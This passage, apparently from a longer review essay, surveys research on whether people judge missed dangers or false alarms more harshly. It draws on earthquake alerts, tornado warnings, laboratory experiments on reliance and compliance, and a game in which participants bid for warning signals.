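Google's earthquake alert system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect an earthquake, then warns people farther away before the strongest shaking reaches them. On 23 April 2025, it sent alerts to more than 16 million phones during a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 67,056 responses to a survey that came with the alert. About half the respondents said the alert had arrived before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% afterwards.

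An alert that arrives after the shaking fails in much the same way as a miss, because it gives people no time to take cover. About 8% of people who received a late alert called it "not helpful at all", compared with about 0.5% of those alerted in time. Respondents who felt no shaking, and to whom the alert may have seemed false, rated it about as helpful as everyone else did, but they were more likely to say they would trust the alerts less in future.

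Worldwide figures are similar. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents found their alert very helpful, as did 79% of those who had felt no shaking. Most of the alerts in this second group were for real earthquakes too weak to feel where the person was, so they were not strictly false alarms. Google also ran both surveys on its own system, and respondents chose whether to answer.

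People who received no alert could not answer a survey attached to one, so the survey left out the clearest misses. Posts on social media can fill part of that gap. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 511 posts on X about the alerts near Istanbul. Of the 35 posts that criticised the system, 31 came from people who had expected an alert and never received one, and four complained of too little warning. None complained about a needless alert, but there were few to complain about. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that the system missed about 9% of cases and sent needless alerts in about 1%.

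In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. Most were still willing to follow the system's guidance, and they showed considerable tolerance for false alerts. The survey does not show that they would have judged a miss more harshly. People may forgive both errors when alerts are new or rare. Bostrom (2022) found high tolerance of both missed and false earthquake alerts on the West Coast of the United States.

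### Why a miss might seem worse

The simplest explanation for why people grade misses more harshly is that misses usually do more harm. If so, people should grade the two errors about equally when neither does much harm. The railway grades fit that prediction well, since the gap between the two errors almost disappeared when the missed person was outside the train's path and at least 40 metres away.

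The smoke detector principle explains why a difference in harm can justify a large number of false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses it to explain why the body's own defences, such as pain, coughing and panic, so often respond when nothing is wrong. Suppose someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and the equivalent of 10,000 calories if there is. If running gives complete protection, it is the better choice on average whenever:

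probability of danger > cost of responding ÷ cost of danger without a response

In this example, the person should run if the chance of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. When the chance is just over 1%, running is the right decision even though about 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary. (Nesse describes 99% of all responses as false alarms, but the share would be lower if some noises more clearly came from a lion.) A false alarm wastes 100 calories, while a miss loses 9,900 more than running would have used, so one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. Johnson (2013) describes a more general version, called error management, in which it can be better to lean towards the less harmful error when people cannot be sure of the truth and one error does more harm than the other.

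The principle explains when frequent false alarms are worth accepting, but not how people judge errors. People might estimate the harm in each situation, or they might dislike misses in general, even when little is at stake. The railway grades favour the first possibility, because a general dislike of misses should have produced a clear gap between the grades for misses and false alarms at every distance. These grades do not test the principle itself, which also depends on the probability of danger. Neither Müller's experiments nor the weather survey varied that probability.

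The Israeli survey comes closer to testing the principle. People were significantly less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. That fits the principle, since missile alerts had come almost daily for a year and the danger was plainly real. But missiles may also have seemed deadlier, and people were more used to missile alerts, so it is unclear from the survey which difference mattered.

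Anticipated regret is another possible explanation. People may judge a miss harshly because they imagine learning that a warning would have prevented the harm. The effect of regret is hard to separate from the effect of harm, because people usually expect to regret greater harm more. Regret also probably doesn't explain the railway grades, since the participants were spectators with no decision of their own to regret.

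Regret is a more plausible explanation in the weather stories, which asked visitors to imagine acting on the forecast. Danger alone does not explain those grades well, because a thunderstorm much stronger than forecast is surely more dangerous than rain without the promised breaks, yet the gap for continuous rain was about twice as large. Visitors may have imagined their annoyance at planning around dry spells that never came. But someone who cancels an outing and then sees the sun come out may also feel regret, and the survey did not ask about either feeling. An experiment could separate the effects of danger and regret by keeping the harm the same and varying whether the person could have avoided it.

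## The view that false alarms do more damage

Supporters of the view that false alarms do more damage look at how people behave after living with an alarm for some time, rather than at the opinions recorded in the surveys and ratings so far. Each false alarm gives people a reason to take the next alert less seriously. If they then ignore an alert about a real danger, the outcome is the same as if the system had missed it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody came when there was one.

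The argument comes down to a simple product:

share of dangers people act on = sensitivity × share of correct alerts people act on

Suppose a system detects 80% of dangers and people act on 95% of its correct alerts. They then act on 76% of all dangers. Lowering the alert threshold so that the system detects 90% of dangers halves the number it misses. But if the extra false alarms reduce the share of correct alerts people act on to 80%, they act on only 72% of all dangers, and the system protects fewer people than before.

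Supporters of this view can agree that a single miss is worse than a single false alarm. They argue that false alarms cause further misses, which people are likely to overlook when they judge one error at a time.

### What each error should do to trust

A rational user's compliance (acting on an alert) should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance (not checking while the system is silent) on the negative predictive value. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) points out that neither response should depend on the other's predictive value. For example, when an alert sounds, the system's past misses are irrelevant because it has not stayed silent this time.

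False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. People who comply less respond to alerts late or not at all, while people who rely less keep checking for themselves, which takes attention away from their other work. If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, they cause both problems and may do more damage than the same number of misses.

### An experiment with mirror-image errors

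Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers deliberately made hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. After some practice, the students did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure.

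Eight students had no help. The others had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One group of eight had an aid that was always right. Another group's aid detected all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect. Silence from the false-alarm aid always meant that nothing was wrong, so a rational student would have ignored the gauge until the aid spoke.

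| Group | Tracking error before any failure or alert | Time to report a failure | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 131 | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 98 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Aid with false alarms | 243 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Aid with misses | 182 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The accuracy score, d′, is a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell failures from normal readings, and higher is better. (The paper's text gives 98 for students without an aid and 131 for those with the perfect aid, but also says that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, so the two figures appear to be swapped.)

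False alarms hurt performance on the monitoring task more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm aid took about twice as long to report a failure as students with the miss-prone aid, and they were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid, while students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert.

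False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. Students with the false-alarm aid tracked the target much worse than those with the perfect aid, even in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent, presumably because they were looking at the gauge when they had no need to. This evidence is weaker, however, because their tracking was not significantly worse than that of students with the miss-prone aid, and they agreed with the aid in 92% of correct silences, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid.

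The experiment fits the fable less well than it first appears, because students with the false-alarm aid still reported 93% of the failures it announced. They responded late far more often than they ignored an alert. Their main mistake was believing false alarms, which they did 35% of the time. Over 80 trials, the agreement rates imply about 15 wrong answers per student with the false-alarm aid and about nine with the miss-prone aid. About 11 of those 15 were false alarms that the student accepted, so much of the lost accuracy came from complying too readily.

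### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be easier to notice than misses. Someone who hears an alert and finds a normal reading knows at once that the aid was wrong, but may learn of a miss much later or never. The aid prone to false alarms also gave 72 alerts, compared with eight from the miss-prone aid, so the interruptions alone may have been distracting.

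Rice and McCarley tested the first explanation in 2011 with simulated X-rays of baggage. Their aid displayed its verdict as a text message in every trial, and participants then learned whether their answer was right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid. In a second experiment, the difference shrank when the researchers presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements. Visibility therefore does not fully explain the difference, and an alert's wording can affect the damage.

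The result may not be robust. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, tried to replicate it with another simulated baggage task. Participants responded faster to real targets when the aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms. But they found no general difference between the two errors' effects on speed or accuracy.

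Wiczorek and colleagues addressed another weakness of the earlier experiments, in which each imperfect aid made only one kind of error. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue signalled a threat or a green cue signalled no threat. In two groups, 90% of green cues were right, and 75% of red cues were right in one group and 95% in the other. The other two groups had 90% of red cues right, and either 75% or 95% of green cues. The researchers measured compliance by how much more readily students reported a threat after a red cue than without any cue, and reliance by how much less readily they reported one after a green cue.

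Compliance did not depend on how often the green cues were right, but reliance did depend on how often the red cues were right. When only 75% of red cues were right, students gave no measurable weight to the green ones, although 90% of those were right. This supports the finding of Dixon and colleagues in systems that make both errors. Students saw a cue and received feedback in every trial, so a difference in visibility cannot easily explain this result.

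Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. Doubt caused by either kind of error would then make them less willing to trust the system's silence. If so, false alarms reduce reliance partly because people consider misses worse, and the result is not evidence against the surveys. The researchers also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of correct alerts.

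Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this explanation by varying the apparent risk. The 72 students did a similar search for the digit 3, earning ten points for a right answer and losing ten for a wrong one. They could give up two points to look at the image again before deciding. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue.

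Students whose aid was prone to false alarms often checked again after both alerts and all-clears in the cancer version, but much less in the tissue version. Students whose aid gave equally reliable alerts and all-clears checked all-clears more often than alerts in both versions. Fear of misses could explain this in the cancer version, but in the tissue version a miss should not have seemed worse than a false alarm. A test of whether risk changed how each type of aid affected checking after alerts and all-clears found no significant effect. Fear of misses is a plausible explanation, but this experiment does not establish it.

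### When false alarms do little harm

People have less reason to ignore alerts when checking them is easy. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill while an aid chimed whenever it classified a cart in a hidden window as full. Four versions of the aid were equally good at telling full carts from others but had different thresholds. The version with the highest threshold detected about 67% of full carts and raised a false alarm in 3% of other cases. The version with the lowest threshold detected 91% and raised a false alarm in 15%.

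Students checked the cart after about 97% of alerts, with no sign that false alarms made them less willing to check. Checking took only a little time from drilling, which earned three points a second, while responding to a full cart earned 100 points. In every version, most alerts were also correct, so this was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the false-alarm aid raised an alert in 80% of trials without a failure.

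The difficulty of the task also matters. Müller notes that most studies in which false alarms did more harm used difficult detection tasks, so participants could not easily see every mistake. When Madhavan and colleagues (2006) compared misses and false alarms on easy tasks, the two had similar effects on trust. Raters in Müller's railway study judged misses more harshly than false alarms.

These results suggest that false alarms do the most damage when they are very frequent, when checking them takes a lot of time or effort, and when users cannot see what the system has missed. Many alarms in real use meet at least the last two conditions, because people install them to monitor things they cannot watch themselves.

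### Drivers, radiologists and pharmacists

Recent research on drivers gives some support to the cry-wolf effect. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes with the help of warning sounds. In the first experiment, the warning system's only errors were misses. The second added false alarms, and participants ignored the sounds whether their reliability was high or low. The researchers interpret this as lost compliance. If so, higher reliability did not restore it, which is odd if people adjust their response to the share of alerts that are right.

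Other simulator studies that the researchers cite found that people complied with alarms to a similar degree at different false alarm rates. In one, drivers did better with a system that raised false alarms than with perfect alarms. They trusted the unreliable system less and had learned to ignore it, so they were less affected when it missed a critical event.

Many radiologists surveyed about an AI tool that flags bleeding in the brain considered its false positive rate a major practical barrier, according to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026). This is unsurprising because few scans in such work show bleeding. The survey did not measure how radiologists responded to the alerts, but it suggests that experienced users may worry about false alarms more than the results on single errors would predict.

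Researchers disagree about what earlier studies found. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) describes false alarms as typically reducing trust less than misses, the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues concluded. The paper is about an AI that checks pills, a task in which a false alarm causes a minor disruption but a miss may lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. Both descriptions could be right for different tasks, especially since trust and performance are different measures.

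### Tornado warnings and casualties

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, and nobody gets hurt if participants ignore an alert. Tornado warnings in the United States are a more serious test. Forecasters at the National Weather Service issue the warnings, and about three in four are false alarms. Researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus the positive predictive value. It differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert.

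Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimated that a decline in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

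This is the most striking evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it does not show that they lead to more deaths than misses do. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning lead times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

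They also did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways their model did not capture, such as the kind of tornadoes that form there or how hard they are to detect. To find out whether false alarms change behaviour, researchers have to ask the people who received the warnings.

### What people do after tornado warnings

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Most were tornadoes, and the researchers finished the interviews for each one within a month. They asked what people had done at the time and compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years.

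People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. The researchers' coefficients imply that where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. These effects are large because county ratios can differ by much more than ten points.

Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. When asked to rate how frequent they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. That ratio did not predict people's ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict whether people acted.

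Part of the reason may be that people mean different things by a false alarm. About 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about an event that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them mentioned mistaken spotters or lies. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and a few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The weather service also has no system for telling people that a warning was false, so someone who sheltered from a storm that produced no tornado may remember the warning as correct.

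It is puzzling that a false alarm ratio people don't perceive could affect what they do. They may become less responsive through experience without being able to say how often warnings are false. But the association could have another cause. The study covered only 17 counties, so it had at most 17 different ratios to compare. The events ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and the researchers' model did not include storm strength. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

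Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such association in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents in the first two surveys estimated that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. The perceived and actual ratios were almost uncorrelated.

The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether respondents said they had taken action after a warning. The estimates leaned slightly towards more action where false alarms were more common, and they were precise enough that an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found is unlikely for this group. But the ratio had limited variation, since about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. People may also remember their response to an old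 warning less accurately than their response to a recent one.

Respondents who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted. An estimate ten points higher went with about 8% higher odds of action. This is probably because people who take shelter notice when no tornado comes, while those who carry on as normal have less reason to remember the warning, and not because false alarms encourage people to shelter. Respondents who rated warnings as more accurate were also more likely to act. Both findings can hold because accuracy ratings and false alarm estimates were almost uncorrelated.

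Most respondents were not angry about false alarms either. They reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. When people explained why they had not acted, 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. These answers do not fit well with the idea that the public has stopped listening, although people may not know, or may not admit, how false alarms affect them.

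Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found more support for the cry-wolf effect in a large regional survey. People who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people with less trust were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. Unlike Lim and colleagues, they found that how accurate people thought warnings were depended partly on their area's actual record of warnings and tornadoes. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, as Lim and colleagues note, so the study does not show that false alarms do more damage.

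| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Association with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action in a recent event | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent event | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action after a past warning | None found |
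| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported action after a past warning | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, including misses | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less action, through lower trust |

The actual false alarm ratio matters more for setting a threshold, because forecasters can change it directly. Two of the three studies that used it found harm, including the only one that measured casualties. But both of those studies compared places that may differ in other ways, and the largest survey of behaviour found no effect. False alarms probably make some people less likely to take shelter, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Trainor and colleagues add that much of the research on hurricanes and floods has found no cry-wolf effect.

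### Judging one error and responding to many

Most of this evidence does not contradict the surveys in which people call a miss the worse error. Women who fill in a questionnaire about mammograms judge errors whose consequences the researchers have described, whereas students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment respond to an aid that has already been wrong many times. A person could consider a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm and still respond late to an alert that is usually wrong.

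Opinions are also a poor guide to responses within a single experiment. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants rated their trust in an automated adviser and chose whether to follow its advice. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the differences in compliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that false alarms affected reliance when they measured it by people's decisions and response times. The effect was not significant when they used people's own ratings of confidence, so a questionnaire might have missed it.

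The number of errors also matters. Lim and colleagues report that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes and that about three in four warnings are false. For every ten tornadoes, that means seven correct warnings, three misses and 21 false alarms. Someone who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would still find the false alarms worse in total, because there are seven of them for every miss.

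Designers who use survey answers to decide how many false alarms to allow may allow too many. The screening experiments did not ask participants to consider that a false alarm might make someone less willing to attend again or to act on the next result. If it does, the exchange rates from those experiments are too high. For tornado warnings, this extra harm could be close to zero, as Lim and colleagues' results suggest, or large enough to cancel the benefit of detecting more tornadoes, as Simmons and Sutter estimated.

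## The view that people do not tell the two errors apart

Many people may notice only that a system is sometimes wrong, whereas the surveys and the experiments on trust assume that people know which kind of error they are reacting to. People may understand the difference between a miss and a false alarm when someone explains it, but not work out how often each would happen or how serious the consequences would be for them. If so, some apparent preferences for one error over the other reflect a failure to estimate these things.

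The main evidence comes from Ugarov and colleagues' game, in which participants could pay $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss and could bid for warning signals of known value.

### What a warning signal is worth

A warning is worth paying for only if it leads to better decisions about protection. For a risk-neutral buyer, meaning someone who cares only about average winnings, its value is the average cost of the best choice without the signal minus the average cost of following it:

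value = min(c, πL) − c × [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f] − πmL

Here π is the chance of the danger, L the loss, c the cost of protection, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The first term is the cost of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. The second is the cost of protecting after every alert, correct or false, and the third is the loss from misses. If the result is negative, the value is zero, because nobody has to buy the signal.

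Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10%. Without a signal, a buyer who never protects loses $2 on average, which is less than the $5 cost of protecting every time. With a perfect signal, the buyer pays $5 in one draw out of ten, or $0.50 on average, so the signal is worth $1.50. A 20% false alarm rate applies to the nine draws in ten that are harmless and reduces the signal's value by 0.9 × 0.2 × $5 = $0.90. A 20% miss rate applies to only one draw in ten. Each miss has a net cost of $15 (the $20 loss minus the $5 not spent on protection), so the value falls by 0.1 × 0.2 × $15 = $0.30.

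When the chance is 50%, the better choice without a signal is to always protect, which costs $5. A perfect signal halves that cost, so it is worth $2.50. The miss rate now matters more.

| Signal | Value at a 10% risk | Value at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 20% false alarm rate, no misses | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| 20% miss rate, no false alarms | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The miss rate and the false alarm rate matter equally when the chance of danger is c ÷ L, which is 25% in this game. Acting on an alert is likewise worthwhile only if more than 25% of alerts are correct. At a 10% risk, if a signal never misses but has a false alarm rate of one in three, exactly 25% of its alerts are correct, so the signal is worth nothing.

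### What people offered to pay

Ugarov and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Arkansas, with 105 participants in autumn 2021 and 102 in autumn 2025. For each warning, the computer picked a cartoon gremlin at random from a group, and the gremlin gave a hint about the ball's colour. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white". One always-black gremlin in a group of five gave a false alarm rate of 20%, and one always-white gremlin gave a miss rate of 20%. Participants saw who was in the group but not which gremlin was speaking.

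Participants first decided about protection without hints and then with them. Next they estimated the chance of a black ball after each hint, and then they bid for hints. Each person made six bids, for three groups of gremlins at each of two risk levels (10% and 30%, or 20% and 50%). One randomly chosen round determined their pay.

On average, the bids were close to the true values, and participants did not react significantly more to the cost of one error than to the cost of the other. Individual bids were much less accurate, with only 22% coming within 50 cents of the true value.

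The averages also do not show an effect of prevalence. When the risk was 10% or 20%, participants overpaid by about 61 cents for signals whose only errors were false alarms, and paid about the right amount for signals whose only errors were misses. When the risk was 30% or 50%, they underpaid by 44 cents for signals with only false alarms and overpaid by 40 cents for signals with only misses, but neither figure was significant at the 5% level.

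The researchers also estimated how far bids drifted above the true value for each extra dollar that an error was expected to cost. Someone who adjusted correctly would show no drift. Among risk-neutral participants whose probability estimates were fairly accurate, the drift at low risk was 58 cents for false alarms and 2 cents for misses, a clear difference. At high risk it was 37 cents for misses and 30 cents for false alarms. Only the drift for misses was significantly above zero, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. The evidence that people react too little to false alarms when danger is rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that they react too little to misses when it is common. (One summary sentence in the paper describes participants as overvaluing these costs, but the abstract and the tables show that they gave them too little weight.)

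The false alarm rate and the miss rate had nearly equal effects on bids at every risk level. Simple carelessness would not produce this pattern. A careless bidder might react half as strongly as they should to both rates, but at a 10% risk the false alarm rate would still have three times the effect of the miss rate.

### Explanations that fall short

Risk aversion could explain only part of this pattern. A risk-averse person fears the $20 loss more than its average cost justifies, and so gives misses more weight relative to false alarms. This could explain why people reacted weakly to false alarms when black balls were rare. But risk aversion should also have made people more sensitive to misses when black balls were common, and they reacted too weakly to misses in that case. The difference between low and high risk largely remained after the researchers accounted for each person's willingness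 to take risks, which they measured from the decisions made without hints.

Risk preferences had some effect. Overall, the bids of risk-neutral and risk-loving participants drifted significantly as errors became more expensive, but those of risk-averse participants did not.

Participants also often misjudged the chance of a black ball after a hint, but those who made smaller mistakes did not adjust their bids any better. Giving small probabilities too much weight, like risk aversion, can explain the results for rare dangers but not for common ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at the first risk level each participant saw, so participants were not just sticking to that level.

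Curiosity may have raised some bids, since in 295 of 1,242 cases participants offered money for a hint that could not have changed their decision. But curiosity does not explain why the two error rates had such similar effects.

### Signs that people mix up the errors

Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many participants treated the two error rates as the same. When asked how they had decided about protection, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. One never paid for protection when all the gremlins were honest, but paid if at least one gremlin of either dishonest kind was present.

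Participants' decisions and estimates after hints test this view more sharply. If a group contains only honest gremlins and gremlins that always say "black", a white hint must be true, because only an honest gremlin could have given it. Yet 28% of participants bought protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. On average, participants put the chance of a black ball at 21%, although it was zero. Similarly, a black hint must be true if the only dishonest gremlins always say "white". Participants underestimated the chance of a black ball by 38 percentage points in that case, compared with about 15 points when every gremlin was honest. Someone who remembers that the group includes a liar, but does not consider what the liar would say, will make both mistakes.

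These mistakes resemble the finding by Wiczorek and colleagues that students stopped relying on all-clears when the alerts were often false. Fear of misses may not be the only reason, because people may take any error as a reason to doubt everything the system does. The same confusion need not reduce compliance. Participants who put the chance of a black ball at about 60% after a black hint, when it was actually 100%, still had good reason to pay $5, and 86% of them did.

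However, the bids alone do not prove that people confuse the errors. The four risk levels in the experiment average 27.5%, close to the 25% at which the two error rates matter equally. Someone who understood both errors but weighed them as if the risk were always average would also have reacted about equally to both. Participants did not ignore the risk level completely, since their average bid rose from $0.86 at a 10% risk to $2.10 at 50%. But they could have raised their bids for riskier draws without changing how they weighed the errors. Changing the price of protection would help separate the two explanations. If protection cost $2, for example, the rates would matter equally at a risk of 10%, well below the average.

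### How ignoring prevalence can look like a fear of misses

Under either explanation, people fail to consider how many more harmless cases than dangerous ones there are when a danger is rare. Suppose someone thinks that an extra percentage point on the miss rate is exactly as bad as an extra point on the false alarm rate, whatever the prevalence. A researcher could convert that opinion into an exchange rate:

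implied false alarms per miss = (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

| Prevalence | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.2% | 499 |

In the game, a miss is always three times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher who tested this person only at a 10% risk would conclude that they gave misses three times the proper weight, while one who tested them only at 50% would conclude that they gave misses a third of the proper weight, even though the person's opinion is the same in both cases.

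High exchange rates for rare diseases may therefore partly reflect low prevalence. Boone and colleagues' figure of 2,250 false alarms per bowel cancer found would still have been 500 if participants had given up only one point of specificity for each point of sensitivity. The typical participant gave up 4.5, so neglect of prevalence cannot be the whole explanation. It also cannot explain why Müller's raters graded a single miss more harshly than a single false alarm, or why people in choice experiments gave more weight to one miss than to one false positive when the survey stated the number of each.

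People who ignore prevalence can give sensitivity too much weight or too little. If an unprotected loss is 100 times as large as the cost of protection, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate matter equally at a prevalence of 1%. Someone who weighs them equally at every prevalence would be too tolerant of false alarms at 0.1% and too tolerant of misses at 10%.

### Neglect of prevalence in other experiments

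Many people also neglect prevalence when they interpret a single alert. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave participants a neutral version of a well-known problem about a medical test. The disease affects 15% of people, and the test is correct for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. A positive result is correct 41% of the time, but more than half of the participants ignored prevalence completely, typically answering 80%. Someone who makes this mistake believes that one alert in five is false, when nearly three in five are, and so has little reason to worry about false alarms.

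Experience corrected the mistake only partly. Participants saw the true outcome after each of 200 rounds, and their average answer fell from 64% to 54%. Another group, which learned from the outcomes without being told the prevalence or the test's accuracy, reached 46%. Esponda and colleagues attribute much of the difference to misplaced confidence. When they told participants after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average ended at 43%.

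But people can also choose badly between warning systems even when they interpret alerts well. Xu (2022), in *Revealed preferences over experts and quacks and failures of contingent reasoning*, explains the problem with a medical example. Of 100 patients, 60 have a tumour, and a doctor must guess who does. One test correctly identifies 42 of the 60 patients with a tumour and 18 of the 40 without. Following it gives 60 right answers, no more than guessing "tumour" every time, so the test is useless. Another test detects fewer tumours, 39, but correctly clears 22 healthy patients. Following it gives 61 right answers, so it is slightly useful.

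In Xu's experiment, 58 students bet on which of two labels a ball would have and won £10 if they were right. Before each of 14 bets, they chose a test from a range in which more accuracy for one label meant less for the other. They chose a useless test about 35% of the time, only slightly below the 41% expected from random choice. In those cases, the best available test would have raised their chance of winning by an average of about 12% in relative terms.

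About 93% of their probability estimates were close enough to the correct answer to earn a bonus, and their bets nearly always matched their estimates, so misreading the results does not explain their mistakes. Xu found that many had followed simple rules, such as making one result as certain as possible. These rules led them to one end of the range or the other, where the test was either the most useful or one of the least useful. According to Xu, people fail to think through how each possible result would change their decision. This differs a little from mixing up the two error rates, but in both cases people judge a test by how accurate it looks rather than by what it would help them do.

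At least one experiment suggests that people do notice the direction of errors. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, asked participants to choose between two sources with opposite biases. Many of them preferred sources biased towards what they already believed, and some preferred sources biased the other way. Both groups must have noticed which way a source leaned, even if they did not always choose the more useful one.

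### From gremlins to real alarms

Most participants in the warning game were students, and only 8% were over 23. That may not matter much if their difficulty was with the arithmetic, since older adults are unlikely to find it easier. About 62% had taken a statistics class, which made no clear difference to how well their bids reflected the cost of errors.

The small stakes are a more serious limitation. Participants could lose at most $25, all of it provided by the researchers, so they had little reason to spend long on each bid. People choosing a cancer test or a smoke alarm may think harder, but they may also be more frightened of a miss, and many would refuse to put a price on a life. The game cannot show how strongly people feel about errors when lives are at stake.

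The neutral setting may also have made the errors harder to tell apart. Patients can easily see that a needless biopsy differs from an undetected tumour, but always-black and always-white gremlins are easy to confuse. The gremlins were also liars, and some participants may have paid for protection because they distrusted the whole group, as they might distrust a faulty device. People may find a real detector's mistakes easier to forgive because they result from ambiguous evidence.

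On the other hand, the game gave participants information that buyers of real alarms rarely have, including the exact prevalence and both error rates. People who cannot use those figures when they have them are unlikely to do better without them. Ugarov and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 73% of Americans preferred a free full-body CT scan to $1,000 in cash, although doctors do not recommend such scans for healthy people. The respondents may have overlooked the possibility of false alarms, but they may also have cared a great deal about finding a cancer early. The money was also hypothetical.

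Participants also bid for signals without having to use them over a long period. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that a smoke alarm that never misses may seem a good purchase at first but much less so after a year of false alarms. If buyers underestimate how often a sensitive alarm will sound when there is no fire, they may choose one they later learn to ignore.

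## How the wording and units of a question change the answer

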